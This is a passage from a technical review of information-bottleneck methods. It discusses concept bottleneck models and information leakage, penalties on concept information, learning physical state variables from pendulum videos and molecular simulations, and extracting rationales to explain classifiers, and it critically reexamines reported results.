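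A low leakage score does not necessarily mean a better concept model. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), an energy-based concept model had a leakage of 0.0017, compared with 0.0523 for an ordinary concept model, because it predicted the label from the image and largely bypassed its concepts.

### An information penalty on the concepts

In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues apply the bottleneck to the concept layer itself. They write Z for the hidden layer before the concepts and C for the concept values, and maximise

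I(Z;C) + I(C;Y) − β I(X;C).

The last term is meant to remove information the concepts hold about the image beyond what is useful. Learned Gaussian noise added to each concept score, as in VIB, makes this possible. The resulting model is trained with two different losses. The *estimator* loss adds β times a direct estimate of I(X;C) to the prediction losses. The *simplified* loss replaces the information terms with a bound that is easier to compute.

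They added both to six families of concept model, by their count, on CUB and two other datasets: AwA2 (50 animal species) and aPY (32 everyday classes). The table gives class accuracy for three of the models. AR-CBM predicts the concepts one after another, using earlier ones to predict later ones.

| Dataset | Model | Without penalty | Simplified loss | Estimator loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Soft, joint | 70.8% | 72.7% | 72.6% |
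| CUB | Hard, independent | 64.4% | 68.9% | 69.1% |
| CUB | AR-CBM | 76.1% | 77.7% | 77.4% |
| AwA2 | Soft, joint | 87.6% | 87.8% | 87.4% |
| AwA2 | Hard, independent | 83.6% | 82.3% | 83.4% |
| AwA2 | AR-CBM | 88.4% | 87.6% | 87.9% |
| aPY | Soft, joint | 79.7% | 85.0% | 86.0% |
| aPY | AR-CBM | 87.3% | 87.1% | 87.9% |

Every model on CUB gained accuracy, but all stayed far below the 91.9% of a network without concepts. On AwA2, the simplified loss lowered class accuracy in four of seven models. In the hard independent model, concept accuracy also fell, from 97.9% to 96.6%.

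On CUB, the penalties improved accuracy much less than longer training did. Training the plain soft joint model for 1,000 passes through the data instead of 100 raised its accuracy from 70.8% to 79.5%, and the penalties then added 1.1 to 1.5 points. The paper also reports two figures for the hard independent model with the estimator loss, 69.1% in the main table and 67.9% in an extended table. Gains of one or two points are hard to interpret when results reported for the same model differ by 1.2 points.

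The leakage scores fell more clearly. With the penalty, the soft joint model's OIS on CUB fell from 4.69 to about 2.0 on a scale of 0 to 100, and its NIS fell from 66.3 to 62.3, where 50 means no impurity. When Galliamov and colleagues removed the most informative half of the concepts, which makes leakage more likely, the OIS was 16.3 without a penalty and 13.3 with one.

But the plain hard independent model, which should not leak at all, had an OIS of 3.77. The penalised soft model scored better than this, so at least part of its fall in OIS must come from something other than reduced leakage, such as concept values that reproduce the normal correlations between concepts more closely. The other two datasets, AwA2 and aPY, add little evidence. For every model, all the average scores on aPY are within 0.1 of those on AwA2, although many vary by 1 or 2 points between runs. Such a close match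 between unrelated datasets is more likely to be an error in the tables than a real result.

Galliamov and colleagues tested this more directly by correcting randomly chosen groups of related concepts and measuring class accuracy after each correction. In their plots, the penalised models improve steadily, while plain soft joint models get worse partway through. Averaged over the number of corrected groups, accuracy on CUB was 54.4% for the plain soft joint model and 65.6% and 64.6% for the penalised ones. On AwA2, it was 84.8% for the plain model and about 92% for the penalised ones.

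However, the CUB averages don't match the plots, because a model that starts at 72.7% and improves with every correction cannot average 65.6%. Unless the averages come from different models or use another scale, corrections reduced accuracy in the penalised models too, but by less than in the plain model. The penalised models also lost their advantage when the researchers replaced 64 of the 112 concepts with random ones. They then averaged 30.5% and 29.3%, compared with 32.1% for the plain model. The researchers see this as useful sensitivity to bad concepts, and we would expect it from a model that relies more on its concepts.

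### What does β control in these models?

If the penalty on I(X;C) produced these improvements, changing its weight should affect the results. Galliamov and colleagues trained the soft joint model at six values of β from 0.10 to 0.90. Class accuracy on CUB stayed between 72.2% and 72.9%, and concept accuracy between 95.7% and 95.9%. They called the results inconclusive and chose β = 0.5. They reported only accuracy for this sweep, so leakage may have changed without being measured.

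For the simplified loss, the derivation explains the flat result. The concepts depend on the image only through the hidden layer, so I(X;C) ≤ I(Z;C). Replacing the first quantity with the second gives a lower bound on the objective:

(1 − β) I(Z;C) + I(C;Y).

The penalty has merged with the reward for the same quantity. After the remaining substitutions, training minimises

label cross-entropy + (1 − β) × (concept cross-entropy − concept entropy).

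For any β below 1, this objective still rewards information in the concepts. β sets only how much the concept term counts relative to the label term, and there is no separate penalty on I(X;C). Raising β from 0.10 to 0.90 cuts the concept term's weight from 0.9 to 0.1, and Parisini and colleagues identified weaker concept supervision as one cause of leakage.

The entropy term does provide some compression. The software estimates it by adding up the logarithms of the noise levels, so training rewards noisier concept values. But this reward is also multiplied by 1 − β, so it weakens as β rises, whereas a bottleneck weight should strengthen compression as it rises. No prior holds the values near zero either, so the network can enlarge the signal and the noise together, which raises the entropy without discarding any information. In the CUB experiments, Galliamov and colleagues also had to stop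 this term from changing the image network, because class accuracy was only 60.8% when they allowed it to.

The estimator loss does penalise I(X;C), with a weight that grows with β. Yet its accuracy was just as flat, and its leakage scores were almost identical to those of the simplified loss (an OIS of 2.00 against 2.01). If β were responsible for the result, two losses that depend on it so differently should not give such similar scores. The noisy concept layer may be responsible instead, since both losses use it and the plain models lack it. A run with that layer and no penalty would separate the two explanations, but the sweep has no run at β = 0.

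The penalties did not always reduce the measured information between image and concepts, I(X;C). They reduced it as intended in IntCEM, a model that represents each concept by a list of numbers. In the soft joint model, however, the plain version had less information about the image than the penalised ones. Galliamov and colleagues suggest that the plain version over-compresses, losing useful features while keeping harmful ones. That is possible, since a total in bits doesn't distinguish useful features from harmful ones. The comparison may also be unsound, because if the plain concept scores have no noise, their mutual information with the image is in principle unlimited, and any finite estimate depends on the estimator.

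The paper's generalisation theorem does not support β = 0.5 either. It promises a better guarantee on the error for unseen data only when

β < 1 / (2√(2N(K + ln(2√N/δ)))),

where N is the number of training images, δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, and K is the KL divergence between the distribution of trained network weights and the one assumed before training. CUB has 4,796 training images in this setup. With δ = 0.05 and K = 0, the most generous case, the limit is 0.0018. The chosen β is about 275 times larger, and even the lowest value in the sweep is 55 times larger. K = 0 would mean that training had left the distribution of weights unchanged. If K were 10,000 nats, the limit would be 0.00005.

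### A penalty on the excess alone

Penalising I(X;C) also penalises information that the concept is supposed to hold, just as VIB's penalty also falls on information about the label. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid this much as the conditional entropy bottleneck does, by penalising only I(X;ĉ|c), the information that the model's concept value reveals about the image beyond the true concept. The penalty has weight γ and uses a separate reference distribution for each concept value instead of each class. For a yes-or-no concept, the reference is a Gaussian centred on +3 for yes and −3 for no, with a standard deviation of 1. The encoder's noise has the same standard deviation, so the penalty is half the squared distance from the relevant centre. A value of 2 for a true yes adds 0.5γ to the loss.

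The penalty reaches zero when every image with the same true concept gets the same distribution of values. This rules out the crow-and-raven trick, but it also penalises justified uncertainty. If a bird's wings are hidden, a value of 0 would be reasonable, but it adds 4.5γ to the loss whatever the true answer is.

Almudévar and colleagues measured leakage by withholding some attributes that help predict the class, then testing how much information the code contained about them beyond what the supervised concepts already implied. They expressed leakage as a percentage of the total uncertainty about the withheld attributes. The table compares an ordinary concept model with three strengths of the penalty. MPI3D consists of images of objects that vary in seven controlled ways.

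| Model | MPI3D leakage | MPI3D accuracy | CIFAR-10 leakage | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CUB leakage | CUB accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 28.1 | 99.9% | 18.5 | 73.8% | 3.8 | 77.6% |
| Low γ | 10.7 | 92.7% | 18.0 | 72.4% | 3.4 | 78.3% |
| Medium γ | 6.7 | 46.0% | 18.1 | 70.8% | 2.8 | 77.4% |
| High γ | 0.0 | 24.9% | 17.6 | 70.5% | 2.4 | 73.5% |

At least on MPI3D, the weight works here as intended, removing the withheld horizontal position from the code. Accuracy then falls sharply, to about the level of models that predict from yes-or-no concepts alone, because the task of naming the object's shape needs that position. On CUB, the medium penalty reduced average leakage by about a quarter with almost no loss of accuracy, although the leakage estimates vary by nearly a point between runs. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by three points and leakage hardly changed.

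Information irrelevant to the task was much easier to remove. The ordinary model's code accounted for 7.4% of the uncertainty about vertical position in MPI3D, and even the low penalty reduced this to zero. Concept accuracy on CUB fell only from 96.3% to 95.8% at high γ.

The penalised models also responded better to corrections. On some datasets, correcting many concepts increased the ordinary model's errors but reduced those of the penalised models. Low and medium weights did best when only some of the concepts were corrected, and a high weight helped most when nearly all were. A user who expects to correct two or three concepts therefore has little reason to choose the highest weight.

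In practice the withheld attributes are unknown, so nobody can choose γ by measuring them. Almudévar and colleagues recommend other scores as a guide, including the OIS. Its rank correlation with their leakage measure was between 0.66 and 0.90 on the five datasets, which is higher than the results of Parisini and colleagues would suggest. The OIS may therefore be useful for comparing models, even though its zero point is unreliable.

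### When the list of concepts is incomplete

The collapse on MPI3D supports an objection to the whole effort. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real lists of concepts nearly always leave out something the task needs, so a model that cannot leak will be inaccurate and people will not use it. The paper proposes permitting leakage that both supplies the missing information about the class and stays separate from the part of the code that a person changes when correcting a concept.

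In Espinosa Zarlenga's example, a model trained on CUB has only 22 concepts, plus 500 extra dimensions with no assigned meaning. With ordinary training, correcting the concepts barely changes such a model's predictions, because the second part can rely on the extra dimensions instead. He therefore adds a second label loss, calculated after setting all the concepts to their true values. Duplicating the concepts in the extra dimensions then does less to reduce the loss, because the second part already receives the correct values.

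This model reached 73.3% accuracy, against 47.6% for an independently trained model with no leakage, and the two models predicted concepts about equally well. Its accuracy also rose when he corrected its concept predictions. He compared the five most heavily weighted inputs for each species in the two models, and an average of 4.3 matched. Two non-leaky models trained from different random starts shared 4.5. Without the added loss, the overlap was 2.0.

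These results refute the claim that leakage always ruins interventions, but they are weaker evidence that the leaky model is as interpretable as the non-leaky one. The 26-point gain in accuracy comes from 500 unnamed numbers, and many small weights on them can outweigh five large ones. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that the non-leaky model cannot explain the missing information either, and that a partial explanation is worth more when the model is accurate. But the non-leaky model at least lets a reader see everything that went into a prediction, including a wrong one.

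His loss also trains the model with every concept corrected, whereas a user will usually correct only a few. Verghese and colleagues' counterexamples concern these partial corrections. Parisini and colleagues add that successful interventions do not rule out leakage, especially in models that represent each concept as a list of numbers.

The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. As future work, Almudévar and colleagues propose an extra latent variable for task information that the concepts miss, so that the named dimensions can be limited to their concepts. The penalty on excess information would then apply only to the named dimensions. Switching off the extra variable would show how much accuracy depends on it.

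### Limiting the number of nodes

Concept values can also be unreliable when nobody supervises them. Many recent models get their concepts from CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. This requires no labels, but related concepts rise together: CLIP gives a high score for "tail" to photographs that show only a cat's face. Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026), in *CHOQOLATE*, accept this overlap and merge correlated concepts into a few latent nodes. Each node computes

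Σ aⱼuⱼ + Σ [bⱼₗ min(uⱼ,uₗ) + cⱼₗ max(uⱼ,uₗ)],

where the u are concept scores between 0 and 1, the second sum runs over pairs of concepts, and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The minimum acts like "both concepts are present" and the maximum like "at least one is". A second layer of the same kind predicts the class from the nodes. The method has no information penalty, so the only limit on the size of the code is the number of nodes.

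Kazmierczak and colleagues plotted accuracy against two measures of the latent space. The first, Attribution Gini, is near 1 when a node depends on very few concepts. The second, Node Coherence, is the average correlation between the concepts a node uses. They varied the number of nodes from 4 to 18 on COCO, where the task was to recognise six types of place from 80 object concepts. With four nodes, accuracy dropped sharply for every method they compared. CHOQOLATE's accuracy plateaued at eight nodes, and adding more only increased repetition between nodes.

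The temperature of the final softmax, which controls how quickly the model becomes confident, had a more gradual effect. It acts similarly to β, because a higher temperature keeps pushing the model to drop concepts.

| Temperature | Accuracy | Attribution Gini | Node Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 65.5% | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 0.005 | 64.9% | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 63.6% | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| 0.05 | 51.9% | 0.97 | 0.46 |
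| 1 | 49.4% | 0.96 | 0.44 |

Raising the bottleneck weight to 0.01 made the nodes far more selective and lowered accuracy by about two points. But the concepts in each node's list were hardly more related to one another, so shortening the list did not make the node's theme clearer. In the main comparison on COCO, CHOQOLATE was more accurate than a standard concept model (64.2% against 53.5%) and had nearly twice the Gini coefficient, but both had a coherence of 0.41.

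Selectivity did not come from keeping less about the input either. On COCO, CHOQOLATE's nodes had the strongest statistical dependence on the original concept scores of any method tested, 0.95 compared with 0.09 for the standard model. On CUB, the Gini was highest of all, 0.98, but accuracy was only 34.2% because eight nodes are too few for 200 species. A separate experiment with the same nominal settings gave 54.6% accuracy, a gap far larger than the variation between runs. A node that depends on one or two concepts is easy to describe, even if the model misclassifies most images.

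The best evidence that the named concepts affect the classifier's predictions comes from deleting them. In Waterbirds, an artificial dataset, water birds usually appear against water and land birds against land, so a classifier can rely on the background. Kazmierczak and colleagues set the weights of nine background concepts to zero after training. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background rose from 46.5% to 68.3%, with a standard deviation of about 10 points. Excluding the same concepts before training gave 60.3%. Someone must know which concepts are misleading to make the edit, but it needs no retraining, and it changed the predictions in the direction the concepts' names implied.

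## Can a bottleneck recover the known variables of a physical system?

People choose the concepts in a concept bottleneck model, and they can leave one out or disagree about its meaning. The variables of a simple physical system are less open to dispute. The angle and angular velocity of a frictionless pendulum determine its future motion, so a code that predicts that motion should contain both quantities in some form. Researchers can withhold them during training and compare them with the code afterwards. The input features of a pendulum video are pixels, so giving each feature its own bottleneck would only describe individual pixels.

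### Compressing two views at once

For a video, the natural target is the future frames, but they have as many pixels as the past frames, and most of those pixels don't matter. The symmetric information bottleneck therefore compresses both past and future. *Deep Variational Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (Abdelaleem, Nemenman and Martini, 2023) develops a neural-network version of this method. One of its examples pairs the activity of thousands of neurons, X, with the joint angles of the moving animal, Y. The code Z_X should keep only the neural activity related to movement, and Z_Y only the movement related to neural activity.

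In the convention used here, the simplest form of the method maximises

I(Z_X;Z_Y) − β [I(X;Z_X) + I(Y;Z_Y)].

The first term favors information that the two codes share, and the second penalizes all the information each code keeps about its own view. The shared information can't exceed the information either code keeps, so each shared bit adds at least 2β to the penalty. In the exact problem, empty codes are therefore optimal once β reaches 0.5, half the limit for the ordinary bottleneck. Abdelaleem and colleagues put the weight on the shared term instead, so their β equals 1/β in the notation used here. Their full version also favors codes from which each view can be reconstructed.

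Leaving out reconstruction makes sense if the aim is to find physical variables, because a code used to reconstruct every pixel has to store details that don't affect the motion. *Representation Learning for Spatiotemporal Physical Systems* (2026) supports this choice. On three benchmarks governed by partial differential equations, models trained to predict latent codes estimated the equations' parameters more accurately than models trained to reconstruct pixels.

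### A pendulum on video

*Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics*, from the same group, applied the simplest form to 1,200 one-second videos of a real pendulum, a rigid rod that sometimes swings and sometimes goes all the way round. Each video has 60 frames, each reduced to 784 grey pixels. X is a pair of consecutive frames, and Y is the pair that starts one frame later. The same encoder processes both pairs, so past and future share one set of coordinates. A small network predicts how the code changes from X to Y.

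Training estimates the shared information by comparing each past code with all 1,024 future codes in a batch. The estimate is high when the true future fits the prediction much better than the others do. The researchers set β to 0.01 here (100 in their convention) and did not rely on it for compression. It mainly kept the codes centred and at a standard scale, while the number of latent dimensions limited complexity.

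The two-dimensional code formed a ring. The pendulum's angle varied around the ring and its angular velocity varied from the inner edge to the outer one, as in the textbook phase space drawn in polar coordinates. The learned rule for moving through the code also had the right equilibria, stable where the pendulum hangs down and unstable where it balances upright. These equilibria are better evidence than smooth colours alone because they depend on how the codes move as well as where they lie.

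The researchers also used the shared information to choose the size of the code. The shared information rose when the code grew from one dimension to two, then levelled off. With batches of 1,024, the estimate cannot exceed 10 bits, so a plateau near that value could come from the estimator's limit. But the errors in reading angle and velocity from the code also fell sharply at two dimensions and then levelled off. The researchers used the same method to choose an input of two frames, the minimum needed to measure velocity, though one frame is enough to find the angle.

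Recovering the angle accurately took about four to eight videos, while angular velocity took about 256. A small network trained to read the angle from the code can succeed with far less data than a person needs to see the angle in a plot. With 64 videos, the latent space was still distorted and its colouring by angle was inconsistent. The ring began to appear at 256 videos and closely matched the known phase space at 1,000.

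### Code size instead of β

These results came from the best of ten training runs, chosen by the shared information on test videos. That choice doesn't require knowing the angle, so someone studying an unfamiliar system could make the same choice. But the other two-dimensional runs were often much worse. The table shows the error in degrees for two ways of reading the angle from the code.

| Code size | Readout | Lowest error | Average of ten runs | Standard deviation |
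|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Linear, on fixed random features | 1.62 | 15.79 | 14.79 |
| 2 | Small neural network | 0.28 | 13.49 | 16.14 |
| 8 | Linear, on fixed random features | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 8 | Small neural network | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.03 |

With eight latent dimensions, almost every run worked, though the codes still lay on a curved sheet with about two effective dimensions. The extra dimensions probably help during training. If the sheet starts out folded over itself, the network can unfold it through a third dimension, whereas in a plane it would have to push the codes for different states through one another.

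Code size is an appealing substitute for β because it is a whole number that a physicist can compare with the number of state variables. Abdelaleem and colleagues point out that when the encoder adds no noise, only the number of dimensions compresses the input. Unlike β, a cap on dimensions restricts how many quantities a code can store, but not how precisely it stores each one.

In the pendulum experiment, though, the code stayed simple without a tight cap on its dimensions. The eight-dimensional code had room for six more quantities but held little extra information, presumably because nothing else in these clean videos helped to predict the next frames. A noisier system might fill the spare dimensions. The study held β at 0.01 throughout, so it can't show whether a stronger penalty would have had the same effect as a smaller code.

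The larger code is harder to read, because a person can't plot eight dimensions and the sheet isn't aligned with any two of them. Counting active dimensions could also overstate the sheet's dimension, since a curved sheet can vary along more than two axes. A sensible compromise is to train a large code first, estimate its effective dimension, then train several codes with that many dimensions and plot the one with the most shared information.

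### SciNet and the questions a code must answer

The idea of checking a compressed code against textbook physics is older. In *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018) built SciNet, whose decoder receives a latent code and a question, such as "where will the pendulum be at time t?" The code has to contain the information needed to answer any of the possible questions. The loss is a squared prediction error plus β times the usual KL penalty, so SciNet is close to a VIB whose decoder also receives a question. Iten and colleagues tested it on four simulated systems and plotted the latent values against the known variables for three of them.

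| System | Known variables | What the code contained | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damped pendulum | Spring constant, damping | Each in its own dimension, with a third unused | 0.001 |
| Two colliding particles | Total angular momentum | Total angular momentum, in the only dimension | 0 |
| One or two quantum bits | 2 or 6 real numbers | Error fell until the code had 2 or 6 dimensions | 0.0001 |
| Sun and Mars seen from Earth | Angles of Earth and Mars around the Sun | Two mixtures of those angles | 0.001 to 0.1 |

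The clearest result is for the pendulum, where SciNet used 50 positions to predict later ones with an error below 2% of the amplitude. One latent dimension varied almost linearly with the damping and another with the spring constant. The KL penalty probably explains why the third went unused. In the collision example, Iten and colleagues set β to zero and gave the code a single dimension, so the result shows that one number was enough, but the penalty played no part in finding it.

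They also argued that the information bottleneck is the wrong tool for counting variables, because one real number can store unlimited information. They instead required a smooth decoder and proved that the code then needs at least as many dimensions as there are independent quantities affecting the answers.

In the planetary example, SciNet arrived at a Sun-centred description mainly because it had to update its code by adding a constant each week. Mars's angle as seen from Earth can't follow this rule, because Mars sometimes appears to move backwards. The angles of Earth and Mars around the Sun can, because the simulated orbits are circular. Any weighted sum of those two angles also changes by a constant amount each week, so SciNet found mixtures of them. The rule didn't separate the planets, much as the loss for an unrestricted Gaussian code doesn't determine its rotation.

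Iten and colleagues acknowledged that their results assume the physical parameters vary independently in the training data. *Operationally meaningful representations of physical systems in neural networks* (2020) addressed this by separating parameters according to how they are used. In *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations*, Muñoz-Gil, Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues (2026) used a related idea to prove a theorem about experiments.

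Suppose one experiment measures the gravitational force on an object, which depends on its mass m, and another measures the force in an electric field, which depends on its charge q. A code could store m and m + q, but predicting the electric force would then take both numbers, when q alone would be enough. Muñoz-Gil and colleagues rule this code out by requiring each experiment to use no more latent dimensions than are needed to predict its outcome. If the second experiment instead measures both forces together, the mixed code is allowed again, and only the mass is guaranteed its own dimension.

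Their network applies this by adding noise to the code. One encoder sets the code's means from the observation, and another sets the noise in each dimension from the choice of experiment, so it can mask dimensions that aren't needed for that experiment. Doing so lowers the KL penalty. The theorem covers ideal minimal codes, and the argument that training finds them is heuristic, though numerical experiments support it. Even an ideal code may store m² instead of m. Still, varying the experiments provides information about the axes that adjusting β cannot.

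### Slow coordinates of molecules

A simulated molecule jiggles constantly but rarely changes shape, and chemists want a coordinate that tracks only the shape changes. Wang and Tiwary (2020), in *State Predictive Information Bottleneck*, trained a VIB to predict which long-lived shape, or state, a molecule will be in after a chosen delay. The method starts with rough guesses for the states, relabels each configuration with the state the model predicts for it, and repeats until the labels settle.

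The first tests used artificial landscapes with valleys placed by design. In one with two valleys, the code ignored the direction that was pure noise. In another with four valleys, the slowest transition took about 152 time units, and two faster ones took 5.3 and 1.5. The method found four states with a delay of 0.5, three with a delay of 2 and two with a delay of 10. It merged valleys when the system moved between them in less time than the delay.

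The test on a real molecule, alanine dipeptide, was stricter than inspecting a plot. The method found the three main shapes chemists already knew. It also predicted where the molecule is balanced between two shapes, so that it should go either way with a probability of one half. Wang and Tiwary started 50 new simulations from each of a set of configurations near the predicted point and counted which shape each simulation reached first. The probabilities clustered around one half. This test checks the latent code against the molecule's behaviour without needing a name for the coordinate.

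Wang and Tiwary chose a weight β between 0.01 and 0.03 from the bend in the curve of prediction error against rate. For the two valleys, the results hardly changed as long as β was not too large. The delay determined how much detail survived. *Information theory for dimensionality reduction in dynamical systems* (2023) gives a theoretical reason why bottlenecks find slow coordinates. Under its assumptions, the most predictive variables are the patterns that decay most slowly. In its numerical tests, successive patterns entered the code at successive transitions, much as dimensions do in the Gaussian case.

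In *Accelerating all-atom simulations and gaining mechanistic understanding of biophysical systems*, Mehdi, Wang and colleagues (2021) pushed simulations along the learned coordinate. This made a small peptide switch repeatedly between left- and right-handed forms, a change that is otherwise very rare.

β matters much more in the latest follow-up, *SPIBER* (Adury and Tiwary, 2026), which estimates how stable each state is from short simulations that visit the states in the wrong proportions. Adury and Tiwary raise β until the number of states the model can distinguish drops sharply, then use the largest value before the drop. This gave 0.1 for a particle in a potential with two valleys, 0.25 for alanine dipeptide and 0.05 for the peptide. The estimated free-energy differences, which determine how much time a molecule spends in each state, were within one unit of thermal energy of the reference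 values. An error of one unit changes the ratio of two states' populations by a factor of about 2.7.

The theory behind this use of β is weaker than the results. Stability depends on both energy and entropy, but the method uses only the average energy at each point in the code. Adury and Tiwary prove that differences in entropy become negligible as I(X;Z) approaches zero. However, a code that distinguishes two states with populations of 90% and 10% must carry at least 0.33 nats of information, so I(X;Z) can't approach zero while the code remains useful. The method's agreement with longer simulations is therefore the main evidence that it works.

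The same experiments show that a readable variable is not always the best one for a calculation. Chemists describe the peptide by the sum of five of its angles, which clearly separates the left- and right-handed forms. Using that sum as the coordinate gave wrong free energies, because many shapes share the same value. The learned code gave better free energies, and Adury and Tiwary then translated its results back to the sum of angles to make them readable.

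### When nobody knows the right variables

All these checks relied on variables the researchers already knew. Colouring a latent space by angle requires measured angles, and training a network to read velocity from a code requires true velocities. A code containing an unfamiliar combination of the two could have supported equally good predictions, but a physicist without the labels might not have recognised the combination. *Learning Minimal Representations of Many-Body Physics from Snapshots of a Quantum Simulator* (2025) used data from a real quantum experiment, but its evidence was also a strong correlation with known control parameters.

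Researchers also built some of the physics into the models. They assumed that the pendulum's state changes only slightly between frames, and they assumed steady motion in SciNet's planetary model. These assumptions are reasonable for familiar systems but may be wrong for a gene network or a flock of birds.

For unknown systems, *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics* suggests testing forecasts under new conditions, checking the latent code for internal consistency, or searching for equations that relate its dimensions. *Physically Organized Latent Spaces in Unsupervised Autoencoders* (2026), which studies aerodynamic data, examines which physical properties of a latent code recur when training is repeated from scratch. Recurrence would help rule out artifacts of a single training run, but not everything that recurs is a state variable. For example, if lighting varied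 between pendulum videos but stayed constant within each one, past and future frames would share it, so a symmetric bottleneck would likely encode it in every run.

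## Do bottlenecks yield explanations and codes that match human ones?

A physicist can check a pendulum's latent code against its measured angle. Film reviews have no such variable to measure, but people can mark the sentences that show whether the critic liked the film, and these can be compared with the sentences a bottleneck selects. Researchers can also compare latent codes with the categories people already use when they name colours and objects.

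### Explaining a classifier with a few words

*Explaining A Black-box By Using A Deep Variational Information Bottleneck Approach* (Bang, Xie and colleagues, 2021) introduced VIBI, which explains the decisions of a trained classifier. VIBI splits an input into chunks, such as words, sentences or small patches of an image. An explainer network gives each chunk a probability, which VIBI uses to draw k chunks. A second network, the approximator, receives only those chunks and is trained to reproduce the classifier's output. The objective is the usual one, I(T;Y) − β I(X;T), but T is now the masked input and Y is the classifier's output, whether or not it is correct.

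Training replaces I(X;T) with an upper bound equal to the KL divergence between the explainer's distribution over masks and a fixed prior, plus a constant. The constant is the entropy of the whole input, which I(X;T) can never exceed, so the bound places no real limit on how much of the text gets through. The penalty only limits how strongly the choice of chunks depends on the input. The researcher sets the length of the explanation by hand, through k.

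The results fit this reading. With five words per review from IMDB film reviews, the approximator agreed with the classifier on between 64.0% and 66.6% of reviews as β varied from 0.001 to 100. *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (2022) describes β as controlling the brevity of VIBI's explanations, but in its own tuning on IMDB the brevity score was 3.81 at β = 0.1 and 3.82 at β = 0.3.

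Bang and colleagues argue that the information penalty also discourages repetition, so that VIBI would select "great, thought-provoking" over "great, great". This seems backwards, because two different words usually carry more information about a review than one word repeated. The variety more likely comes from the prediction term, since a second "great" hardly improves the approximator's prediction.

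The table shows how often the approximator agreed with the classifier as k changed. L2X is an earlier method equivalent to VIBI with β = 0, and VIBI used β = 0.1. Each digit image has 49 patches.

| Amount kept | L2X | VIBI |
|---|---|---|
| Review, 5 words | 63.8% | 65.7% |
| Review, 1 sentence | 72.7% | 73.1% |
| Digit, 4 patches | 65.0% | 77.5% |
| Digit, 6 patches | 51.1% | 70.1% |
| Digit, 10 patches | 83.5% | 93.3% |

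Both methods did worse with six patches than with four. Extra patches can't remove information, so training must vary a lot, even though these results are the best of three runs. Training uses a soft mask that dims the unselected patches instead of deleting them. With that mask and four patches, VIBI's agreement was 94.8%. Much of what the approximator used therefore came through patches that the explanation leaves out, which resembles leakage in a concept model.

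Bang and colleagues also tested the explanations on people. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw five words from a review that the classifier had judged correctly, and labelled the review positive, negative or neutral. Their labels matched the classifier's 44.7% of the time with VIBI's words, 35.6% with L2X's, and about 34% with words from two other standard methods, LIME and saliency maps.

However, the classifier never answers "neutral", so a person who guessed positive or negative at random would match it half the time. People shown VIBI's words answered "neutral" less often (22% of answers, against 42% to 49% for the other methods), but they also picked the wrong sentiment more often (33%, against 17% to 24%). VIBI's words were more emotionally charged, but when people did choose a sentiment, they matched the classifier 57% of the time with VIBI and 66% with LIME.

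For digits, 16 graduate students rated from 0 to 5 how well the highlighted patches captured each digit's key features. VIBI averaged 3.53 and saliency maps 3.45. These ratings measure whether an explanation looks sensible, not whether the classifier relied on those patches.

### Setting how much text to keep

Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, built the selection into the classifier itself. An explainer reads the whole document and gives each sentence j a probability θⱼ of being kept. A predictor then answers from the kept sentences alone, which form the rationale. The loss is

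cross-entropy + β Σⱼ KL[Bernoulli(θⱼ) ‖ Bernoulli(π)],

where a Bernoulli distribution describes a single yes-or-no draw and π is the share of sentences that the researcher wants to keep.

If π is 0.2, keeping a sentence for certain adds ln(1/0.2) = 1.61 nats to the sum, and dropping one for certain adds ln(1/0.8) = 0.22. For a ten-sentence document, keeping two sentences for certain and dropping the other eight adds 5.0 nats, while keeping all ten adds 16.1. Keeping each sentence at random with probability 0.2 adds nothing. So π sets the target length, and β sets how much a firm choice must improve the prediction to offset the penalty it adds.

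This gave good control over length. With a target of 20% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the explainer kept 22% of sentences on average, while a more direct penalty on the number of sentences kept only 4%. The bottleneck models, which kept between 20% and 40% of the sentences, also scored 0.4 to 2.2 points higher than models trained with that penalty on all five classification tasks in the table.

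| Task | Score, all text | Score, bottleneck | Score, human-marked text only | Agreement, bottleneck | Agreement, with some human marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (checking claims) | 89.5 | 84.7 | 91.8 | 45.5 | 66.6 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 66.8 | 62.1 | 76.6 | 24.3 | 54.4 |
| Movies (sentiment) | 91.0 | 84.0 | 97.0 | 39.6 | 43.4 |
| BoolQ | 65.6 | 65.2 | 85.9 | 16.5 | 32.3 |
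| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 52.1 | 46.3 | 71.7 | 10.0 | 13.3 |

Agreement, scored from 0 to 100, measures overlap with the sentences that people marked as evidence. It is low even though a passage counts as a match if its overlap with a human-marked passage is as little as 10% of their combined length.

On every task, the model that read only the human-marked text outperformed the one that read everything. Some of this advantage may come from the marks, since people often know the answer when they mark the evidence. The result still suggests that a short rationale doesn't have to lower accuracy, and that the bottleneck models lost accuracy largely because they failed to find the right sentences.

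Human marks on a quarter of the training examples helped much more than compression did, raising the score to 88.8 on FEVER and 66.4 on MultiRC, close to the scores with the full text. But Paranjape and colleagues replaced the information penalty with a loss for predicting the marks, so the improvement is not evidence for the bottleneck.

They also varied π on FEVER. Longer rationales raised accuracy but lowered agreement with the short passages people had marked, so tuning π for accuracy alone will produce rationales that match the human evidence less well.

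Even a well-chosen rationale shows only which sentences a model used, not how it used them. One model was given the claim that "unforced labor" is a reason for human trafficking, along with a document that described *forced* labour. It wrongly classified the claim as supported, probably because "forced" and "unforced" look alike, but a reader of the rationale can only guess at the cause.

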